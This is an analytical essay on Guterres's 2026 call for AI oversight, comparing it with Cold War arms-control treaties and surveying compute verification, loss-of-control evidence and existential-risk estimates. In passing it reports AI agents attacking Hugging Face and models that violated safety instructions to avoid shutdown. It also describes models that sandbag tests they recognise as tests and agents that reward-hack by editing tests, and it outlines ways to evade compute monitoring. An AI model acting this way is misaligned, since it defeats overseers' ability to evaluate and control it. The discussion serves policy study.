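Guterres wanted the leading AI countries to "share information on emerging safety risks", which has a fairly close precedent in the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, urgent messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American planes heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

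The hotline carried only what leaders chose to send, but in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each also promised to keep improving its own safeguards against such accidents, as it saw fit. Shortly before Guterres's speech, Washington proposed to Beijing a similar notification mechanism for AI incidents.

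Guterres wanted countries to share more about accidents than the 1971 US-Soviet agreement required. In Barbados in November, he asked for greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The 1971 agreement was meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and neither side had to explain what had gone wrong.

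The useful part of an AI incident report is the explanation of the cause, because developers in different countries train their systems in similar ways and may share the same faults. The explanation also reveals the most, so a government might agree to report an incident but refuse to discuss its cause.

### Limits that each side could check from outside

The nearest precedents for "common safeguards" are the test ban of 1963 and the missile limits of 1972. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but no treaty bound them to the pause. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a series that included the largest man-made explosion in history. The end of the pause supports what Guterres said about isolated and unverifiable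 pauses, although this one held for nearly three years.

The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Instruments in other countries could detect the fallout from a test in the open air, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. To police a complete ban, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The negotiators settled for banning the tests that each side could detect without entering the other's territory. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries went on to explode hundreds of bombs underground.

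The 1972 agreements, known as SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles and restricted the defences against them. Each side counted the other's launchers with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide missiles from them. The freeze did not limit warheads, and satellite images did not show how many a missile carried. Engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, so both arsenals kept growing while both governments obeyed the rules.

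In all of these agreements, rival governments accepted the same limit at the same time, as Guterres wants the AI powers to do. But the things they limited were much easier to observe. An AI safeguard might require a model to refuse to help someone make a dangerous virus, and satellites can't check whether the model complies.

Responsible pacing has no real precedent among these agreements. They capped the number of weapons or restricted where countries could test them, but none required countries to hold back a new weapon until experts understood its risks.

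### Inspectors

The strongest precedent for independent oversight is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA, the agency that Guterres suggested in 2023 as a model for AI, inspect their nuclear industries. Each of these countries tells the agency how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras that would show if anyone moved material between visits.

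The nuclear inspection system failed badly in Iraq, which ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. They had concentrated on the sites that countries declared. Governments then drew up an additional agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and access to more places in the countries that accept it. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

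Guterres's most ambitious request, for independent oversight that covers the leading AI powers, has the weakest precedent. The leading nuclear powers never agreed to anything like this for their own weapons, and the IAEA has never inspected those of the United States or the Soviet Union. Both countries let it into some civilian plants, but its inspections exist mainly to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

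The United States and the Soviet Union eventually allowed inspections of each other's missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and eliminated 2,692 of them. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors were not independent, but working for the rival government gave them a strong reason to look closely. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside AI companies would have a similar permanent presence, but they would not work for a rival government.

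Joint testing is the hardest request to match with a Cold War precedent. None of these treaties had American and Soviet engineers examine each other's weapons for faults. In the nearest case, a 1988 experiment, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada and Kazakhstan, to agree on a way of estimating the size of underground tests. They were testing their instruments, not the safety of the bombs. AI testers might also do well to start by checking their methods. American and Chinese laboratories could run the same test on a model that anyone can download and see whether they get the same answer, before either has to show the other anything secret.

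### Uranium, model weights and chips

Nuclear inspection works because a bomb needs a physical material that is scarce and hard to make. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. A country needs reactors or enrichment plants to produce that much. If someone steals some of it, the amount in storage no longer matches the records.

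The most valuable part of a finished AI model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in under fifteen minutes and leave the original in place, so nothing would be missing. A company can guard its weights and might catch someone copying them, but it can't prove to an inspector that no other copy exists.

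Inspectors would therefore have to look earlier, when a company trains the model. Training requires chips, which are physical objects. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced ones, so governments have fewer places to watch than they do with uranium ore. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type many AI companies have used for training, needs large buildings, cooling equipment and well over 100 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city. Of everything that goes into an advanced AI model, large computing clusters are probably the most similar to missile launchers, which satellites can count.

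The fewer chips a violator has, the longer it takes to exceed a treaty's limit on AI training. Suppose a treaty bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> basic arithmetic operations. An H100 chip performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would reach the limit in about a month. Someone cheating with 1,000 hidden chips would need nearly eight years.

AI is mostly a civilian technology, as critics of the analogy often point out, and so is most of what the IAEA inspects. Inspecting AI would be harder, though, because its civilian and dangerous uses look so alike. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference. But the same chips can train a model that designs medicines one week and a model that breaks into computer networks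 the next. To tell the two uses apart, an inspector has to learn something about the work itself, which a company will want to keep secret.

Private ownership would also make an AI treaty harder to carry out than a nuclear arms treaty. The American and Soviet governments owned their missiles and could give them up. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to impose it on companies with customers, investors and lawyers, and some of those companies would have more technical staff than the agency supervising them.

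Governments may also have less reason to want a limit on AI. By the 1960s both superpowers expected to suffer terribly in a nuclear war, whereas a government may believe it can win an AI race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump told the Assembly on the day Guterres spoke, according to Moyo. A government that believes this will see any limit as a risk of losing. Both superpowers also sought an advantage in weapons while they negotiated, so the contrast is not complete. But their leaders agreed on the hotline and the test ban soon after the missile crisis had frightened them both, whereas the attack on Hugging Face did little damage and frightened far fewer people.

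### Research on verifying limits on AI training

Most proposals for verification start from chips and data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres, and groups them partly by how much access they need. Some need no help from the country under suspicion. Since 2025, the research group Epoch AI has published estimates of the size of the largest data centres, based on satellite images and public documents such as building permits. Outsiders can therefore already monitor large data centres roughly as satellites monitored missile launchers in 1972.

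Knowing what the chips are being used for is harder. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. If states used several methods at once, a cheat would have to defeat all of them. But the methods apply to work that uses thousands of advanced chips, and in 2025 engineers still had to build or thoroughly test some of the devices.

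*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed putting an extra processor beside each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would monitor how the chip is used and could enforce a limit on training without showing the model to an inspector. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had earlier suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. An inspector who found a snapshot could ask the owner for the records of that training run, then repeat parts of it to check whether it produced those weights.

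Each method leaves gaps that another might fill.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | A large data centre and its approximate size | What the chips are computing; small or scattered sites |
| Chip registers and site visits | Declared chips that have disappeared or moved | Chips that nobody declared; what happens between visits |
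| Monitors on network traffic and power use | Many chips working together on a large training run | Work disguised as ordinary use; sites without monitors |
| Security features inside chips | Use beyond a permitted limit | Older chips without the features; successful tampering |
| Snapshots and repeated training | False records about how a developer trained a model | Training on chips that save no snapshots |
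| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects and plans to cheat | Small, loyal teams; projects in which AI does most of the work |

A secret nuclear programme needs thousands of engineers, any of whom might reveal it. If AI systems take over more of the research, a secret AI project will need fewer people and will therefore have fewer potential whistleblowers.

Better algorithms weaken every method that depends on size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, after two years the cheat with 1,000 hidden chips could train in about one year a model that would previously have taken eight. A fixed limit would repeat the mistake of 1972, when negotiators froze the number of launchers while each missile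 became more powerful. A treaty could lower its limit as algorithms improve, but it would then cover more computers and require more intrusive inspections.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requiring owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary servers, which no satellite could find, so the plan depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards and locating those already sold.

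Developers can also spread training across several places. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on computers spread over three continents. The model was tiny by the standards of the leading companies, and slow connections make this approach inefficient for the largest models. But an inspectorate that looked only for huge buildings would miss this kind of training.

Even perfect verification of this kind would measure how much computing a developer had used but would not establish whether the resulting model was safe. It would therefore suit an agreement to slow down much better than one on common safeguards, which would also require testing the models themselves.

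### Starting before verification is ready

Supporters of an AI agreement can reply that arms control also began without good verification. The 1963 test ban had no inspections, and the 1972 limits relied on satellites. The superpowers did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. If they had insisted on inspectors from the start, they would probably have reached no agreements in the 1960s and 1970s.

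In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concluded that verifying rules on large-scale AI development need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had managed, given enough preparation. That preparation would include developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. He also recommended building an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments wanted to.

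The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a reason not to rely too much on this reply. It banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which Russia did not admit to until 1992. Biology is a closer comparison to AI than missiles are, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons and a stolen sample can be grown into more.

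How much verification an agreement needs depends mostly on how much a country could gain by cheating. A country that fails to report an AI incident gets a small advantage at most, so governments could start exchanging reports now and improve the checks later. A country that secretly breaks a limit on training might gain a decisive lead, or think that it would, so few governments would accept such a limit without good verification. The early nuclear agreements followed this pattern. The hotline needed no checking, and negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 ban because they could not agree on how to check for them.

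The reply is weaker on timing. The superpowers had 25 years to get from the 1963 hotline to the inspectors at Votkinsk, and the basic design of nuclear missiles changed slowly enough for negotiators to keep up. The SALT I talks took two and a half years. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time, so waiting until verification is ready has a drawback that it did not have in 1963.

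### The state of the nuclear treaties

Much of the system that Guterres held up as an example has since collapsed. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002. It left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

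The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would extend the 1963 ban to underground tests, has never entered into force. Verification is no longer the main obstacle, because a worldwide network of some 300 monitoring stations can now detect underground explosions far smaller than those that worried the negotiators in 1963. But the United States and China have not ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. That year Guterres called on the remaining countries to ratify it "without delay", according to the United Nations. The politics got worse even as detection improved, and the same could happen with AI if researchers work out how to monitor chips before governments want to do it.

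In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres described the nuclear shadow as "lengthening once more". Cold War history still supports his argument that bitter rivals can agree on limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades, but it gives less reason to expect such limits to last.

The Cold War comparison is also of little use for China, which has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. An AI agreement would therefore depend on the United States and China, which have almost no experience of inspecting each other's weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden, then the US president, and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check that either country keeps to this principle.

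## Whether missing accountability is what makes AI dangerous

Guterres never set out his case about accountability step by step, but what he told the General Assembly amounts to a short argument:

1. The capabilities of AI are growing faster than people's understanding of them.
2. The companies that hold these capabilities do not answer to any overseer with enough access, skill and power.
3. AI is therefore a grave danger, but governments can avoid it by supplying the oversight.

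The conclusion also assumes that AI can do grave harm and that oversight can prevent it. Guterres relied on the second assumption, the weakest part of his argument, when he said that "the danger is not technology".

### Whether capability is outrunning understanding

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July 2026. The members assessed existing research on civilian AI and ran no experiments. The report presents what they broadly agreed on, so no member has to endorse every point. The United Nations says their first comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

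The evidence for rapid progress is strong. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The Panel also cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

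Understanding is harder to quantify, but the Panel listed several reasons why testers are struggling. Some are mundane. A model may have memorised the answers to a published test during training, and many tests have become so easy that they can't distinguish a very capable model from a better one. More worryingly, models may be able to detect when they are being tested.

Suppose testers build a practice network to find out whether a model can break into a company's network, and the model fails to get in. The failure is useful evidence if the model can't distinguish practice from real use. But a model that can, and that has learned that high scores on such tests lead to restrictions, may have held back. The Panel thought a model could do this with or without a person's instructions. Repeating the test would not help, because the model could hold back again.

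Researchers are trying to get around this by looking inside the models. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this is informative only if that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. They can also train a detector to predict from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest. Outsiders can check such a detector on a company's private model only if the company gives them unusually deep access.

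There is clearly a gap between what AI can do and what people understand about it. Whether the gap is growing is a matter of judgement, because nobody has a scale for understanding that can be compared with AI's test scores. It seems reasonable to think it is growing, since the tests are becoming less useful for measuring AI's abilities. But high scores don't directly measure danger, and the Panel noted that AI was still unreliable and weak at some complex projects.

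The Panel called the resulting problem an evidence dilemma. Governments that wait for firm evidence about a risk may get it too late to act. If they act early, they may write rules for a danger that never occurs and miss a real one.

### Whether anyone oversees the companies

The Panel wrote that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", because AI has no equivalent of the rigorous independent testing of medicines and aircraft. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some leading developers restrict models that cross certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves, without outside verification. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instruments, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that few include a measure of whether they work.

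The Panel cited Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* for its remark about goodwill. Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the Panel, and the two groups drew on much of the same research. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement between two independent inquiries.

AI companies already face some accountability. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act. People can also sue, and the Panel described American lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. Guterres's claim must therefore be that these forms of accountability are inadequate.

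An adequate overseer would need to be able to inspect the system, understand it and make the company change what it does. Courts can award damages, but usually only after someone has suffered harm and proved the cause. Evaluators a company invites in may have the skill and some access, but they can't penalise anyone. The Commission has real powers, though they are new. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. On this reading, Guterres is largely right.

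His argument also applies to the overseers. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed. The Panel's findings may still be correct, and anyone can check them against the research it cites. But if the UN wants companies to be open about their conduct, it will have to disclose who backs its own experts.

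### The evidence on loss of control

People can already do serious harm with AI, for example when criminals use it to help with cyberattacks. It is more disputed whether AI could do catastrophic harm by escaping human control.

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Its advisory panel included one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Like the Scientific Panel, Bengio and colleagues reviewed existing research. They concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way to regain it, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was. If people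 are safe mainly because the systems are limited, people will become less safe as the systems improve, even if the companies behave no worse.

The 2025 edition distinguished two ways of losing control of AI, which a House of Lords Library briefing summarises. In the passive case, people stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes them to automate. In the active case, AI systems themselves undermine human control. Accountability is a good remedy for the passive case. A hospital that must answer for every treatment decision has a strong reason to keep a doctor checking the software. It is less clear how accountability would stop a system that was evading the doctor's checks.

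By July the Scientific Panel was reporting evidence that AI systems in laboratory experiments had violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Researchers often design these experiments to create a conflict between a system's task and its instructions, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined a case from outside the laboratory, the Hugging Face attack. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. No person had directed the agents' individual steps. In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions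 for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

The brief also explained how training can produce a misaligned goal. Developers often train an agent by rewarding it for completing tasks. For example, an agent might earn points when a program it wrote passes a test. If it edits the test instead, it earns the same points with less work, and training strengthens its tendency to look for shortcuts. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers did not intend to teach this tendency, and later telling the agent not to cheat may not remove it.

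The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate the probability or timing of one, so no figure in the brief supports Borenstein's description of the danger as slight. The Panel did not find the uncertainty reassuring either, noting that stopping this one attack did not show that people could control more capable agents.

Some critics think the Panel misread the case. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the system did what its makers had built it to do. They wrote that agents will predictably take harmful shortcuts when they have a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. Dignum had contributed to the UN's work on AI as a member of Guterres's High-Level Advisory Body. They also objected to the Panel's statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of going unrewarded,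 because it treats generated text as evidence of motives. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects on similar grounds to the word "rogue", which Guterres used in his speech two weeks later.

The critics are right that people chose the training, the safeguards and the access the agents had. The Panel partly agreed, saying the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. But if a company trains a system and the system does something the company had forbidden, the company has a control problem, whether or not the system has anything like a motive. Someone who writes a computer virus can also lose control of it, though the virus has no motives.

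### Accountable developers without a reliable method

A company could be open with inspectors, face heavy penalties for failure and still lose control of its AI, because nobody yet knows how to make a highly autonomous system reliably safe. The Scientific Panel wrote in July that reliable methods for retaining control over such systems were lacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a subject for research.

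Guterres's comparison of AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy leaves out the role of technical knowledge. After a plane crash, investigators can usually recover the flight data, find the part that failed and tell every airline to replace it. Accountability makes airlines follow that advice, but engineers first have to know what to advise. With AI, investigators may learn exactly what an agent did and still be unable to tell developers how to train the next one so that it never does the same thing.

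Tucker and colleagues would put more weight on legal liability. They think corporate misbehaviour is sufficient grounds for action, even if the debate about catastrophe remains unsettled. This is persuasive for the harms AI does now. But courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing its conduct with accepted good practice. Plenty of accepted practice exists for isolating a dangerous program from the internet, but much less exists for giving an AI system the right goals, so a company could meet the standard and still cause a disaster. The Panel wrote that liability for advanced AI raises hard questions about causation and reasonable care.

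It added that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its expected bill is at most $1 billion. Fear of being sued would give it no reason to spend more than that on prevention, although society would gain from spending up to $50 billion. Liability is least effective against the largest disasters, and no one could enforce it after a disaster that left no courts.

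The best reply on Guterres's behalf is that an overseer can refuse permission in advance. A drug regulator doesn't need to know how to make a medicine safe, because it can withhold approval until the company shows that the medicine is safe. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. An AI regulator could likewise put the burden of proof on developers and prohibit them from building any kind of system that nobody can show is controllable.

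This reply preserves much of the argument, but it depends on trustworthy tests. Unlike a drug, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The regulator would also have to act before training or internal use, because agents can cause damage before a company releases them. And it would have to keep refusing, perhaps for years, while companies in other countries carried on. Accountability would then be a limit on the speed of development, which Guterres requested separately as responsible pacing.

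His proposals are therefore better than his slogan. If the lack of accountability were the whole danger, companies that accepted oversight would not need to slow development. Guterres seems to know that it is not the whole danger. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) quotes him saying in February that the Scientific Panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", which implies that it was not one yet.

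The slogan does capture a danger that better engineering would not remove. A company or government with perfect control over very powerful AI could use it to spy on people, manipulate them or keep itself in power. The Panel warned that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could "enable authoritarian capture". The technology would then be working as its owners intended, and the missing protection would be accountability.

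### The case that extinction talk is overstated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case against this kind of alarm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argued that a laboratory can improve a model quickly, but companies and public services take much longer to build useful products around it, and longer still to reorganise their work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which gives people time to find and fix problems.

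Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a badly misaligned system would gain enough power to cause a catastrophe. An AI purchasing agent that took its orders too literally would reveal the fault by buying the wrong supplies, long before anyone put it in charge of a power grid. They argued that people could also control AI without perfecting its goals, by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it off, as they do with other software. They regarded catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, and worried that measures to prevent it, such as restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to find and repair faults. They preferred to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks.

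Some of the Panel's evidence supports them. The Panel cited research finding relative employment declines of about 15 per cent among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, but near-zero effects in Denmark, which suggests that the technology's effects depend heavily on institutions. It also noted that factories had electricity decades before they gained much from it, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. More than a billion people now talk to AI every week, but many organisations have yet to rebuild their work around it.

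The evidence from 2026 gives less support to the idea that slow adoption protects people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in training and evaluation at OpenAI. They could damage somebody else's systems without any hospital or electricity company adopting them first. The more AI companies use AI to develop its successors, the less the pace of the wider economy limits them. The Panel reported that developers were using AI to write 75 per cent of their new code.

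Narayanan and Kapoor can also cite the attack, because ordinary security of the kind they recommend might have prevented it. Whether such measures will keep working is still disputed. The Panel doubted that safeguards designed today would hold once agents could understand and plan around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use AI to improve their controls as AI itself improves. Neither view has much direct evidence yet, because agents that capable do not exist.

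The disagreement matters less for accountability than one might expect. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in November 2025 with contributors to "AI 2027", lists points on which the two sides agree. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and may destroy humanity. Both sides agreed that researchers had not solved alignment, that nobody should give AI control over critical systems, and that transparency, auditing and incident reporting would help. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if systems as capable as people in every respect were built and deployed this decade. These views differ sharply from Trump's "hoax" remark. A government persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor could support most of what Guterres said about accountability and still reject a slowdown.

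Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. The Panel, for example, reported an estimate that people had used AI to turn images of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries into sexualised fakes. It would be a serious failure if ministers spent their time on hypothetical superintelligence and neglected those children.

The evidence on public opinion does not support the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and immediate harms remained their greater concern.

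A survey can't show how diplomats divide their time, though, which is much scarcer than voters' concern. The Global Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, so time spent on rogue agents leaves less for children. Guterres dealt with this by asking for independent oversight for both. An inspector who can demand a company's test results can check for sexualised images of children and for signs that a model is evading its safeguards. The two causes therefore compete less for oversight than for research money or political attention.

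### AI, climate change and inequality against the strict definition

Guterres lists inequality beside AI, so one could also object that "existential" has come to mean little more than "very bad". The researchers' definition requires extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Applying that definition to each of the three threats shows how much the diplomatic use of the word obscures.

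In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave rough probabilities of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years: about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, about 1 in 1,000 from climate change, and 1 in 6 from all risks together. He gave no figure for inequality. The probabilities were his own judgements rather than calculations, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. He made them before ChatGPT existed and before most of the evidence described above.

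AI meets the definition if AI systems could gain so much power that people could never regain control, or if a small group could use obedient AI to rule in a way that nobody could ever overturn. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows that either is likely, but the Panel's findings make the first hard to dismiss, and the concentration of the industry does the same for the second. Better accountability would help most against rule by a small group.

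Other forecasters have given much lower figures than Ord's. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Ord's figure also counts catastrophes that people survive, but that explains only part of the difference.

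The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. People who underestimated the speed of AI progress may also have underestimated its dangers, though the one mistake does not prove the other. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that all estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, since forecasters have neither past extinctions to count nor an accepted theory to calculate from. That is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 3 and 10 per cent, but it does not justify treating the risk as zero.

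Climate change is a weaker candidate under the strict definition, although the harm it does is far more certain. Heat, crop failure and rising seas are already killing people and could make some countries uninhabitable. Ord found it hard to see how warming could end humanity or prevent it from ever recovering, because large areas would probably stay habitable even in very bad cases. Luke Kemp and colleagues responded to this sort of reasoning in *Climate Endgame* (2022), arguing that scientists had studied the worst cases too little to rule them out. They were especially concerned that warming could set off famine, war and disease together.

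If Ord's figures are even roughly right, AI and climate change should not be ranked as equal existential threats. Even if his estimate was three times too high for AI and three times too low for climate change, the chances would be 1 in 30 and 3 in 1,000, and AI would still be about eleven times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. A government could still reasonably spend more on climate change, because it has to deal with the damage that is certain as well as the small chance of an existential catastrophe.

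Inequality alone does not meet the definition. People have lived in very unequal societies for thousands of years, and many of those societies later became more equal. Inequality could qualify only if it became permanent, for example if the owners of AI no longer needed anyone else's work and could put down every revolt. But AI would then have made the inequality permanent, so the case would belong under AI.

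Inequality fits better as what Ord calls a risk factor, something that makes existential catastrophes more likely without causing one directly. His main example is war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if people knew that no such war would happen. A tenth of his 1 in 6 estimate for total risk is 1 in 60, much more than he gave climate change. If inequality had a tenth of the effect of great-power war, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would contribute 1 in 600, still more than his figure for climate change. A risk factor can therefore deserve as much attention as a direct threat, and Guterres would have had a respectable argument for putting inequality on his list.

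The argument depends on whether inequality causes that kind of war. In *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (2013), Lars-Erik Cederman, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Halvard Buhaug found that civil war was more likely where whole ethnic groups were shut out of power or were much poorer or richer than the rest of the country. Earlier statistical studies had found little connection between civil war and the gap between rich and poor individuals, which is what most people mean by inequality. Neither finding is strong evidence about war between great powers. Guterres's link between inequality and conflict is plausible for some kinds of inequality and war, but the evidence does not support a general claim.

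Calling inequality "existential" too did bring it some attention. The day after the press conference, Common Dreams ran the headline *Not Just AI and Climate—Inequality Also an 'Existential' Threat* (2026). But the wider use weakens the warnings about AI and climate. A finance minister who hears inequality called an existential threat, and knows that humanity has survived it so far, may conclude that the word is only emphasis and discount it when Guterres applies it to AI, where some of the experts who use it mean it literally.

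## How governments responded from September to December 2026

Less than an hour after Guterres asked the General Assembly for common safeguards on AI, Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Borenstein reports. Over the next ten weeks, governments made some progress on Guterres's smaller requests, partly through work they had begun before he spoke, but his larger requests remained proposals.

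### Trump's objections to international control

Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would encourage the technology while monitoring its risks, according to Moyo. He preferred "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that American government documents will also use the new name. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people at almost everything, so the new name could cause confusion in agreements that must define which systems they cover.

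Trump rejected limits mainly because of competition with China. This is a good argument against limits that only American companies would obey, but a weaker one against limits on both countries, because Trump also said that America was winning, and a leader keeps its lead if everyone slows down equally. To oppose limits on both countries for this reason, he would have to doubt that China would comply, which is a problem of verification and not a reason to reject all limits.

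Trump also distrusts the people giving the warnings. He told the Assembly that those who now say AI will kill everyone had once said the same about global warming, and had given the world 12 years. Borenstein points out that the 2018 UN report Trump had in mind said the world was 12 years away from 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming, not from everyone dying. Studies now expect the world to reach that level of warming within a few years. The comparison is also odd because several of the people warning about AI that month ran AI companies and had nothing to do with climate reports.

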